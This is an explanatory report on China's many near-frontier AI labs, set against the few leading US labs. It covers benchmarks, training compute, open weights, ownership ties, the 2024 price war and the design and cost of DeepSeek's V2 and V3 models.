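# Why China has many AI labs near the frontier and no clear leader, and how this differs from the United States

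## What a frontier lab is, and who builds frontier models in each country

The world's strongest general-purpose AI models come from companies in the United States and China. A single general-purpose model can answer questions, write software, read images and work through long tasks using other programs, whereas older AI systems each did one job. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the main contenders for first place. In China, a dozen or so companies build strong models some months behind the American ones, and which of them has the best model keeps changing. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the contrast as one or two champions against a swarm.

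The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any model has reached by a given date. A frontier lab is a company, or a division of a company, that trains its own general-purpose models at or near that level. The number of frontier labs depends heavily on how "near" is defined, which is a matter of choice. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a single score that currently combines nine sets of tests in knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, July 2026) set the cut-off just above 50 points and counted six labs at the frontier, up from two in early June: Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), Moonshot (57), SpaceXAI (54), and Z.ai and Meta (51 each). Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese. A cut-off of 55 would have left only Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot. Google, one of Gul's three American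 contenders, is on neither list.

The definition also requires a lab to train its own models, which excludes Skywork, however good its products are. The Singaporean company used to train language models from scratch but later switched to adjusting models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models.

### What training a model takes

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. In pre-training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, cut into word fragments called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. In post-training, developers train the model further on worked examples and on tasks whose answers a program can check. This turns it into an assistant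 that can follow instructions and use software.

Training and running models takes processing power, or compute. A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations in a pre-training run is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For each token, each parameter takes about two operations when the model makes its guess (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the software works out the correction. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, from July 2025, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. It was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) gives that figure for a Singaporean model built on Qwen. Six times 22 billion times 36 trillion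 is about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which matches the estimate from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released about two weeks later, is about fourteen times higher, though it labels that estimate speculative.

Those operations need thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. In *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, published by the state-run Global Times, Chi and Xu (2026) reported that China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, trained a mid-sized model on 8,192 Huawei chips, and that the food-delivery company Meituan used a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Chips differ in speed, so analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. Chi and Xu also reported that the founder of the start-up MiniMax gave the company's new M4 model 50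 out of 100 and blamed a shortage of compute.

Researchers are the other scarce input, and the two countries' labs appear to differ in how many they have. Alibaba credited 177 contributors on Qwen3, by Interconnects' count, while Google credited more than 3,000 on Gemini 2.5. The real gap in staff is probably smaller, because companies differ in how freely they credit contributors.

Frontier labs also need money for computing. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 58% of its revenue, according to a company filing summarised in the weekly news review *科技要闻｜科技周回顾（11.2～11.6）* (高, 2026). That figure presumably covers serving customers as well as training. The final training run is only part of a lab's computing costs, since researchers also use compute on experiments that never become products, and every user's question adds a little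 more.

### Open and closed models

Once a lab has trained a model, it can publish the weights or keep them private. Customers use a closed model by sending requests to the developer's servers, through an app or an API (a connection that lets one program call another). For example, OpenAI has not published GPT-6 Astra's weights or said how many parameters it has, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Anybody can download an open-weights model, run it on their own machines and train it further. The press often calls such models open source, which slightly overstates their openness, because developers seldom release the training data and some licences restrict use.

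Chinese labs publish the weights of far more of their best models than American labs do, but the same company may publish some models and keep others closed. From January 2025, Alibaba kept its largest Qwen models, the Max line, closed and published smaller ones. In August 2026 it made the weights of Qwen3.8-Max downloadable. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* connects this change to competition from Moonshot and Z.ai. Alibaba's next flagship, Qwen4-Max, came three months later and was closed again, with smaller versions to follow, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). In the United States, OpenAI and Google keep their flagships closed but have published the weights of some smaller models.

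### Labs inside larger companies

Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot are each both a lab and a company. Other labs are teams within companies whose main income comes from other products: Qwen is in Alibaba's cloud division, Seed is the research arm of ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), and Google DeepMind belongs to Google. Elon Musk's xAI moved from the first group to the second in 2026. It merged with the rocket company SpaceX and was renamed SpaceXAI five months later, in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

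A parent company gives a lab money and, perhaps as important, users. *Forget the Leaderboard* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) divides the Chinese labs into those that own their distribution and those that have to rent it. ByteDance can put a new model into apps that people already use, and its Doubao assistant had 419 million users in September 2026. A stand-alone start-up has to win customers one at a time or sell through another company's cloud. The parent's other businesses also want chips, so a rich owner does not guarantee a lab a large share of the company's chips.

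Chinese labs are also linked by ownership, so they are not entirely independent rivals. Alibaba has invested in five of the twelve labs that Tech Buzz China tracks, and was a lead investor in Moonshot, whose Kimi models compete directly with Alibaba's own Qwen models. Tencent is backing DeepSeek's latest funding round, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). Large American technology companies also hold stakes in AI start-ups.

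### The companies in December 2026

SpaceXAI, Meta and Amazon are behind the three leading American companies. SpaceXAI released its flagship model, Grok 4.6, in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Meta's October announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026), calls the company's newest model a frontier model, which is a fair description on some rankings.

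The Chinese companies fall into three groups. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are internet companies with large businesses in shopping, video, messaging and search. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (which uses the name Z.ai abroad), MiniMax and StepFun exist to build models, although DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Zhipu out of Tsinghua University. The third group comes from other industries. Xiaomi makes phones and household goods, Meituan delivers meals, and Huawei sells telecoms equipment and AI chips, and builds models largely to show what those chips can do. *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* (Osawa) compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash each developing a large language model from scratch. In April 2026 Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro tied with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as the best open-weights model in the world, by the scores in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open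 weights model launches* (2026).

In the table, "both" marks a company that publishes the weights of some important models and withholds others.

| Country | Owner (and lab, if it has its own name) | Model family | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | OpenAI | GPT | Mostly closed |
| US | Anthropic | Claude | Closed |
| US | Google (Google DeepMind) | Gemini | Mostly closed |
| US | SpaceX (SpaceXAI) | Grok | Mostly closed |
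| US | Meta | Muse | Closed |
| US | Amazon | Nova, Ergo | Both |
| China | Alibaba (Qwen) | Qwen | Both |
| China | ByteDance (Seed) | Doubao, Seed | Mostly closed |
| China | Tencent (Hunyuan) | Hunyuan, or Hy | Both |
| China | Baidu | ERNIE | Both |
| China | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Open |
| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi | Mostly open |
| China | Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | Mostly open |
| China | MiniMax | MiniMax | Mostly open |
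| China | StepFun | Step | Mostly open |
| China | Xiaomi (MiMo) | MiMo | Mostly open |
| China | Meituan (LongCat) | LongCat | Mostly open |
| China | Huawei | Pangu | Both |

Sources disagree on how many Chinese companies build frontier models. Gul writes of dozens of companies with competitive models. Tech Buzz China, which looked in May 2026 for labs still trying to reach the frontier, counted ten, leaving out Baidu and Huawei. It also reported that two companies had dropped out. The model and infrastructure teams of the start-up 01.AI went to Alibaba, and Baichuan turned to healthcare. Gul still counts Baichuan as a model maker. Much of the difference depends on whether a count includes any company with a model family or only those trying to keep up with the best. Baidu still releases models. Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), the state news agency's review of November's AI news,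 names it with Alibaba and Zhipu among the companies that released new models that month.

### What "no standout lab" can mean

The statement that China has no standout lab can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

"No clear leader" can mean that no Chinese lab leads the world. Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 highest among Chinese models and 22nd overall for 16 to 22 November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). That rank exaggerates the gap between labs, because Arena ranks models rather than companies, and Google alone held the top three places. Chinese models can also lead on narrower tests. In August, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max ranked first worldwide on Artificial Analysis' index of agentic ability, meaning skill at using tools to carry out multi-step tasks, as 华尔街见闻's *Artificial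 Analysis榜单* reported. The claim that no Chinese lab leads the world therefore has to be about general capability.

A separate claim is that no Chinese lab stays ahead of its domestic rivals. SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing project, treats models within one point of each other as tied. In November 2026 it ranked three models joint first in China: Alibaba's Qwen4-Max with 61.61 points, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 61.46 and Tencent's Hy4 with 61.01, according to 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026). Arena's voters that month ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro seven places below Moonshot's older Kimi K3. One ranking on one date can't settle who leads in China, and a tie in November doesn't rule out one lab having led all year. To count as the leader, a lab would need a clear lead across several rounds of releases.

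By that standard the United States has no standout lab either. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for roughly a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place on Artificial Analysis' index, according to its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The group of leading labs also changes. That same month Google's best model stood tenth on the same index, behind one from Meta, and Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that industry insiders were wondering whether Google could still catch up. Ten weeks later Google was first on Arena, Meta was fourth and Anthropic seventh. The comparison is therefore between three US companies that trade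 first place in the world, with a few others close enough to join them, and a larger number of Chinese companies that trade places just behind them.

The third possible claim is that no Chinese lab has a dominant share of the country's chips and money. A lab with several times its rivals' compute would stand out in one sense even in a year when its models disappointed. The Chinese labs certainly do not have equal resources. Tech Buzz China noted in May that ByteDance was discussing spending up to $70 billion on data centres and chips for 2026, which no start-up on the list could match. Whether that makes ByteDance dominant depends on what Alibaba and Tencent have, and on how much of the money reaches the people training models. A large stock of chips also does not guarantee the best model. Epoch AI estimates, in figures it again marks as speculative, that xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven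 times the training compute of GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored slightly higher on the Capabilities Index, 150 against 147, with overlapping margins of error.

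## From state plans to a hundred models, 2017 to 2024

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Under the plan, Chinese AI was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world in some technologies by 2025. By 2030 China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time).

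The plan sought several leading AI companies rather than one national champion. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists "a number of the world's leading AI backbone enterprises" among the goals for 2020. One of the four principles it sets out is that the market should dominate, with companies choosing the technical route and the government doing the planning, policy support and regulation. When the science ministry picked companies to lead the effort in November 2017, it gave each a separate field: self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek.

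The State Council claimed that China already led the world in speech and image recognition, but admitted that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Some Americans took the ambitions very seriously. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, predicted in November 2017 that China would catch up by 2020 and be ahead by 2025. *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2025) takes this forecast as its starting point.

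### The computer-vision boom

Investors backed image recognition, where China was already strong. Four companies that sold facial recognition and similar systems, SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk, became known as the "four little dragons of AI". They reached large valuations and then struggled. The US government put them on a trade blacklist over the alleged use of their products against the Uighur minority, and new capital became hard to find. Only SenseTime and CloudWalk went public, and their profits stayed weak, according to *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (Triolo and Schaefer, 2024).

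The investors who had lost money on the dragons wanted the next generation of AI companies to turn a profit sooner. The boom may also have made people complacent. Zhao Hejuan (2023), who runs the technology news site TMTPost, argued in *Beware of the Widening Gap in the AI Field* that the facial-recognition companies had led many Chinese to suspect, wrongly, that their country was ahead.

### Large models before ChatGPT

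In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and Chinese developers soon built models of similar size. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 of the large models that Chinese teams released between 2020 and 2022. Many came from partnerships between companies, universities and government-backed institutes. The most prominent institute was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which the science ministry and the city of Beijing had set up in 2018. It produced the WuDao models with Tsinghua University and others. Huawei built PanGu-α with Peking University, the state-backed Peng Cheng Lab and a start-up called Recurrent AI. Peng Cheng Lab also supplied computing for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Alibaba worked with Tsinghua on the first of its M6 models.

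Several of these models had more parameters than GPT-3. PanGu-α had 207 billion and ERNIE 3.0 Titan had 260 billion. WuDao 2.0, which BAAI announced in the summer of 2021, had 1.75 trillion, and Alibaba's M6-10T reached 10 trillion that autumn.

Those numbers were a poor guide to ability. M6-10T used only a small part of its parameters for each token, and Alibaba trained it for just ten days on 512 chips. Ding and Xiao put its training compute at 5.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than 2% of GPT-3's. WuDao 2.0 was a family of separate models for text, images and other uses, and no paper clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-parameter version that made headlines.

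PanGu-α also shows that a model can be large but undertrained. Huawei's team stopped training after 40 billion tokens, about 0.2 per parameter. GPT-3 had about 1.7, and in 2022 Google's DeepMind found that around 20 made the best use of a given amount of compute. PanGu-α used roughly a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, despite having more parameters. Alibaba planned to train its PLUG model for 120 days but stopped after 35. Ding and Xiao attribute both early stops to limited compute.

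Not every Chinese lab was short of compute, though. The server maker Inspur used slightly more compute to train Yuan 1.0, released in October 2021, than OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. An English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, then a leading test of language understanding. By late 2021, at least a few Chinese companies could match the scale of GPT-3. They were about a year and a half behind OpenAI, which had meanwhile been working on what would become ChatGPT.

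### Why none of them became ChatGPT

OpenAI made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a GPT-3.5 model on example conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. It released ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022. Chinese commentators asked why, five years after the national plan, the breakthrough had not happened in China (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025).

One answer was that Chinese labs had optimised for the wrong thing. Huang Minlie, a Tsinghua professor with an AI start-up, pointed out that OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, looked unimpressive on academic benchmarks, perhaps even worse than earlier models, but had amazing results with real users. Huang argued that a company with many users collects data that improves its model, which brings in more users. Chinese labs had little chance to start that cycle. In January 2023 Ding and Xiao could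 find only four Chinese models or model platforms open to the public, and two of those required an application stating the user's background and purpose.

Li Di, head of the chatbot company Xiaoice, thought that OpenAI's advantage came from focusing its time and effort on language models, and that others could build up the same experience. Both views appear in ChinaTalk's *ChatGPT*, a set of translated interviews from December 2022.

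Other researchers blamed a lack of money and patience. Bao Yungang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences listed the need for visionary leaders, excellent teams and large sums. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua said that no Chinese company was investing heavily in basic research, as Jiang reported in *China's ChatGPT quandary the result of a lack of vision*. *What is hindering domestic teams from researching products like ChatGPT?* (2022), an essay by a Chinese engineer, describes managers who would ask of any new idea which customer could use it, how much it would earn and why nobody else had thought of it. Such managers might never have approved a project like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The essay also argues that American technology companies can afford research with no immediate use because they sell to a larger market and so earn more.

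Some people in the industry blamed censorship. The Chinese chatbot ChatYuan shut down in early 2023, and the stated reason was violations of regulations, according to Asia Business Daily's *ChatGTP Technology Level, Hard to Catch Up" China's Confession*. A company that could lose its product over a bad answer had good reason to keep it from the public, but doing so would also have deprived the company of the user data that Huang thought so important. He Baohong, of a state-backed think tank, saw language as a handicap, according to Trivium China's *The future of China's AI chatbots* (2023).

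US limits on chip exports cannot explain much of this, because they began only in October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT's release. The argument about impatience is more convincing, since it fits both the engineer's account of project approvals and investors' behaviour after the computer-vision boom. But it is an explanation after the fact, and it would also have to explain why Google, which had plenty of money, chips and researchers, didn't release something like ChatGPT first. Bao noted that one could ask the same question about Stanford and MIT.

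### The rush of 2023

By February 2023 every major Chinese technology company was working on a chatbot, according to *China's ChatGPT Fever* (Zhang, 2023). The online retailer JD.com announced ChatJD, and the games company NetEase planned to put a chatbot into one of its games. Beijing's city government offered support to companies building rivals to ChatGPT. The price of Nvidia's A100 chips rose by half in two weeks, according to a SenseTime co-founder cited in the South China Morning Post's *China's ChatGPT ambitions must overcome US trade restrictions*.

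The consultancy CCID counted about 130 large language models launched in China from 2019 to July 2023. BIIA's *China year in review AI race turns to drumming up adoption* reports that 64 of them came out in the first seven months of 2023. The Internet Society of China counted more than 80 that August, according to Cheng (2023), in *Catching up, eyeing edge in chatbot niches*. A year later the figure usually given was at least 200. Triolo and Schaefer counted companies instead of models and put the number of developers at about 50 in June 2024. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, thought two or three really good models would be enough for the whole country.

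### The six start-ups

Six start-ups attracted much of the investment and became known as the "AI tigers": Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, 01.AI and StepFun. Several of their founders had worked on China's earlier AI projects.

Zhipu is the oldest. The Tsinghua professors Tang Jie and Li Juanzi founded it in 2019, according to Caproasia, and Tang later led the WuDao project. One of the first WuDao models, from March 2021, was called GLM, and Zhipu's models still use that name. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had earlier co-founded Recurrent AI, one of Huawei's partners on PanGu-α. Yan Junjie, who had been a vice-president of SenseTime's research institute, left the company to found MiniMax some months before ChatGPT appeared, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts*.

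The other three founders came from established technology companies. Wang Xiaochuan, who started Baichuan in 2023, had run the search engine Sogou. Jiang Daxin left a senior research post at Microsoft to found StepFun. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who had become an investor, announced a venture called Project AI 2.0 in spring 2023 (China Daily, *ChatGPT fever sparks plans for better alternatives in China*, 2023). The venture became 01.AI.

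So the people with experience of large models spread across many companies. This was probably easier because the early projects had been partnerships, so no single employer had all the researchers behind WuDao or PanGu-α. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, was not one of the six and took no outside money at the time. Some attempts ended quickly. A co-founder of Meituan came out of retirement in early 2023 promising to build a Chinese OpenAI, fell ill, and sold his startup to Meituan that June.

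### What the model registry shows

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to file a generative AI model with the authorities before offering it to the public. The regulator checks whether the model is safe, including whether it produces politically forbidden content. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March, but the general public had to wait until August, when the authorities approved the first eight models. The number of approved models later grew to 117, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*.

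Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 registry filings up to November 2025 and found that private companies dominated throughout. State-owned companies have filed far fewer models of their own: Inspur had seven, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. Many other public bodies in the registry build models for narrow purposes, such as CivilGPT, from Tongji University's civil engineering college. On this evidence, the central government was not running the industry, although it could decide which products reached the public.

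Local governments had more influence on the number of models filed. Dozens of cities pay a one-time reward of between 500,000 and 5 million yuan ($71,500 to $715,000) for each filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its top reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. These sums are meaningful for a small company. For comparison, MiniMax spent about $535,000 on rented computing for the last stage of training its M1 model. Five provinces, including China's richest, account for more than 80% of the filings. Qian suspects that some filings owe more to the subsidies than to any technical advance.

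The registry is much less useful for counting frontier labs. It includes companies that adapt or simply deploy someone else's model. It usually records a model family only once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry with all of DeepSeek's other releases. It omits models for internal company use, military research and services abroad. A total in the thousands therefore shows how many organisations offer AI services in China, but only a small fraction of them train large models from scratch.

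### How large companies backed the labs

In the United States, the large cloud companies invested billions of dollars in two start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had raised its commitment to about $13 billion by early 2023. Under the terms Zhao described at the time, Microsoft would hold about 49% of the company and take 75% of its profits until it had recovered its money. Microsoft also supplied the computers OpenAI used to train its models. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and doubled that sum a year later. Google committed up to $2 billion to Anthropic in October 2023. Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic with cloud computing, including chips they designed.

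Chinese start-ups were raising far less. Triolo and Schaefer counted 26 generative AI start-ups that received significant investments in 2023, and put the valuations of Baichuan, MiniMax and Zhipu at $1.5 to $2 billion each. Microsoft's commitment to OpenAI was more than six times the valuation of any of the three.

China's AI startups also had overlapping investors. By mid-2024 Alibaba held stakes in Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan and Moonshot, and Tencent had bought into several of the same companies. Zhipu's shareholders include Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi, all of which now compete with it. After MiniMax listed on the stock market in January 2026, Alibaba owned 12.52% of it and Tencent 2.37%, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax pops in Hong Kong debut* (2026).

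Investors had reason to spread their money across several start-ups. Training a model was expensive, nobody knew which start-up would succeed, and many investors remembered the computer-vision companies. A partner at the investment firm Crystal Stream Capital told Chinese media that "everyone is swarming in, and everyone is diversifying their risks".

American companies hedged as well. Google was building Gemini while it funded Anthropic, and Microsoft invested in the start-up Inflection before hiring most of its staff in 2024. The clearest differences from China are that the American investments were larger and went to fewer labs. Microsoft, Amazon and Google gave OpenAI and Anthropic enough money and computing power to compete with the largest technology companies in the world, which no backer did for a Chinese start-up.

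### Alibaba's investment in Moonshot

Moonshot was less than a year old when it raised more than $1 billion in February 2024, at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. Alibaba led the round and disclosed in May that it had invested a total of about $800 million in Moonshot and owned roughly 36% of the company.

Reportedly, about half of Alibaba's investment in Moonshot came as cloud credits rather than cash, which would mean some $400 million that Moonshot could spend only on Alibaba's computers. The arrangement suited both companies. Moonshot needed chips more than almost anything else, and its founder, Yang, said the price of access to them had changed every day for a long period. The credits cost Alibaba less than their face value because its cloud prices include a profit margin. Alibaba received shares in return and could also count the credits as cloud revenue once Moonshot used them.

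Microsoft had also paid for much of its OpenAI stake with credits. But Microsoft had no comparable language model of its own at the time and depended on OpenAI's for its products. Alibaba had Qwen, and the Qwen team could not use the chips that Alibaba rented to Moonshot. Triolo and Schaefer thought it likely that the large Chinese cloud companies were reserving computing power for their own models and for the start-ups in which they had invested most heavily. Moonshot probably had high priority, but not the highest.

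Tencent joined Alibaba as a Moonshot shareholder in the start-up's next funding round, in August 2024, which valued it at about $3.3 billion. Two of China's largest internet companies now owned stakes in Moonshot while selling competing models.

### The price war of May 2024

Developers who build on a closed model pay separate per-token prices for the text they send and the text they get back. In early May 2024 DeepSeek released a model that cost 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens, far less than its rivals charged. Most of them responded within about two weeks.

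| Model | Date | Old price (yuan per million input tokens) | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu GLM-3 Turbo | 11 May | 5 | 1 |
| ByteDance Doubao Pro | 15 May | New product | 0.8 |
| Alibaba Qwen-Long | 21 May | 20 | 0.5 |
| Alibaba Qwen-Max | 21 May | 120 | 40 |
| Tencent Hunyuan-lite | 22 May | 8 | Free |
| Tencent Hunyuan-pro | 22 May | 100 | 30 |

Baidu made two of its smaller models free on the same day that Alibaba cut its prices. Triolo and Schaefer put ByteDance's new price at 99.8% below GPT-4's. The deepest cuts were to light models, which are cheap to run. Alibaba and Tencent reduced the prices of their strongest models, Qwen-Max and Hunyuan-pro, by about two-thirds. Triolo and Schaefer thought the main aim was to attract developers, who could now experiment for almost nothing.

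The internet companies could afford the price cuts because a developer who starts with a cheap model may later buy storage, databases and other services from the same cloud. Start-ups that sold only access to their models had no other income, and their costs were rising. By one estimate, the contract prices that Chinese AI start-ups paid for cloud computing had gone up by 50% since the previous summer. Some of the companies that rented them computing power were now undercutting them. Kai-Fu Lee said that 01.AI would not match the cuts, which he called a fight in which both sides lose.

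The damage from the price war is hard to estimate, because the start-ups were already losing money and most had income besides token sales. Zhipu earned much of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, charging $250,000 a year for a system with eight Huawei chips. Token prices had little effect on this business. Zhipu's revenue rose from 124.5 million yuan in 2023 to 312.4 million in 2024, while its gross margin fell from 65% to 56%. MiniMax relied on consumer apps, many of whose users were abroad, and its revenue grew from $3.5 million to $30.5 million over the same period. It spent $189 million on research and development in 2024, about six times its revenue, so even much higher prices would not have covered its costs.

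The price cuts made it very hard to pay for frontier training by selling model access in China. That left the start-ups more dependent on their investors, several of which were also their competitors. Triolo and Schaefer expected some smaller companies to be forced out. 01.AI, one of the two tigers that later dropped out, switched in early 2025 to building workflow systems for other companies, mainly with DeepSeek's models. Zhipu stayed in, and in February 2026 its listed company, Knowledge Atlas, raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% and told investors that the market was moving on from a "blind price war".

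## DeepSeek's lead and how rivals closed it, 2024 and 2025

DeepSeek was a small research company that a hedge fund had started a year before its DeepSeek-V2 model set off the price war. By the end of January 2025 DeepSeek was the most famous AI company in China and looked like the country's standout lab. Its rivals caught up within about three months, partly by using methods that DeepSeek had published.

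### A hedge fund with 10,000 chips

DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, uses computer models to trade Chinese shares. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2015, and by 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion). It bought far more AI chips than trading required. Its first large cluster had 1,100 chips and cost about 200 million yuan. The second, from 2021, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and cost 1 billion yuan. In 2023 at most five companies in China had more than 10,000 such chips. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reported that Liang attributed the purchases mainly to curiosity about what AI could do.

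High-Flyer's engineers saved money by using a version of the A100 that plugs into ordinary servers. It ran at about 83% of the speed of Nvidia's own A100 servers, and the whole cluster cost about half as much, according to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024).

In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and a month later it set up DeepSeek. The fund had lost money after regulators cracked down on its kind of trading, but it reportedly still managed $8 billion (Fortune, 2025). Liang talked to venture capitalists in 2023, but they wanted products and a way to sell their shares sooner than a research lab could promise, so High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek itself.

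In July 2024 Liang told a Chinese interviewer that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money (translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*). He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they learned less from the same data. Together, these gaps would mean four times the compute for the same result.

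Liang was speaking for a company with a rich parent, whereas most Chinese start-ups were short of money as well as chips. DeepSeek may also have had more chips than it disclosed. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek shared around 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips with High-Flyer, many of them slower versions made for China.

DeepSeek hired mostly new graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university. Nobody on the V2 team had come back from a job overseas. Researchers could use the training cluster without asking permission. One of V2's main innovations began as a young researcher's own idea, and a team then spent months getting it to work. A project like that would have had trouble getting approval from the managers described in the 2022 engineer's essay.

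### What V2 and V3 changed

V2 and V3 are both mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. V2 used 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters, and V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion of its 671 billion. In an ordinary language model, every token goes through one large block of calculations in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller blocks instead, called experts. Most layers of V3 have 256 of them, plus one that handles every token. For each token, a component called a router scores the 256 experts and picks the top eight. V3 can therefore hold a lot of knowledge while doing about as much arithmetic per token as a model one-eighteenth its size.

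Google had used this design for translation in 2020 and the French company Mistral released a well-known example in late 2023, so V3 was not a sudden development, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out. DeepSeek used smaller experts and found a better way to spread work among them. If the router keeps picking the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually discouraged this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted each expert's score, lowering it slightly when the expert had too much work and raising it when the expert had too little.

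DeepSeek also reduced the memory needed to run the model. A language model refers back to every earlier token when it writes the next word, so the chips store a set of numbers for each token. In long conversations, this store limits how many users a chip can serve. V2 and V3 keep a compressed version and expand it when needed, a method called multi-head latent attention. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 128 attention heads of 128 numbers each. Ordinary attention of that size would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores 576, a saving of more than 98%. Patel and colleagues give a smaller saving, about 93%, and the exact figure depends on the older design used for comparison.

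These savings let DeepSeek charge so little for V2. Liang said the price left a small profit, and that he was surprised when larger companies with higher costs matched it.

V2's lead was mostly in price. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released four months later, beat it on most of the tests in DeepSeek's own comparison, including a set of competition maths problems (54% against 43%). V3 scored 62% on those problems and beat the Alibaba model on nearly everything else. It also outperformed Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which uses 11 times as many parameters per token, on most tests.

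### What V3's training run cost

DeepSeek reported the chip time for V3's final training run and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour per chip. The run used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
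| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The reported hours are plausible. Pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. To finish in the reported hours, each chip had to average roughly 340 trillion operations per second, about a third of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster. With 2,048 chips, pre-training would have taken 54 days.

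But $5.6 million is only the cost of renting chips for the final run. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and the cost of building a data centre. Patel and colleagues were confident that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent well over $500 million on hardware, and estimated the two companies' total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

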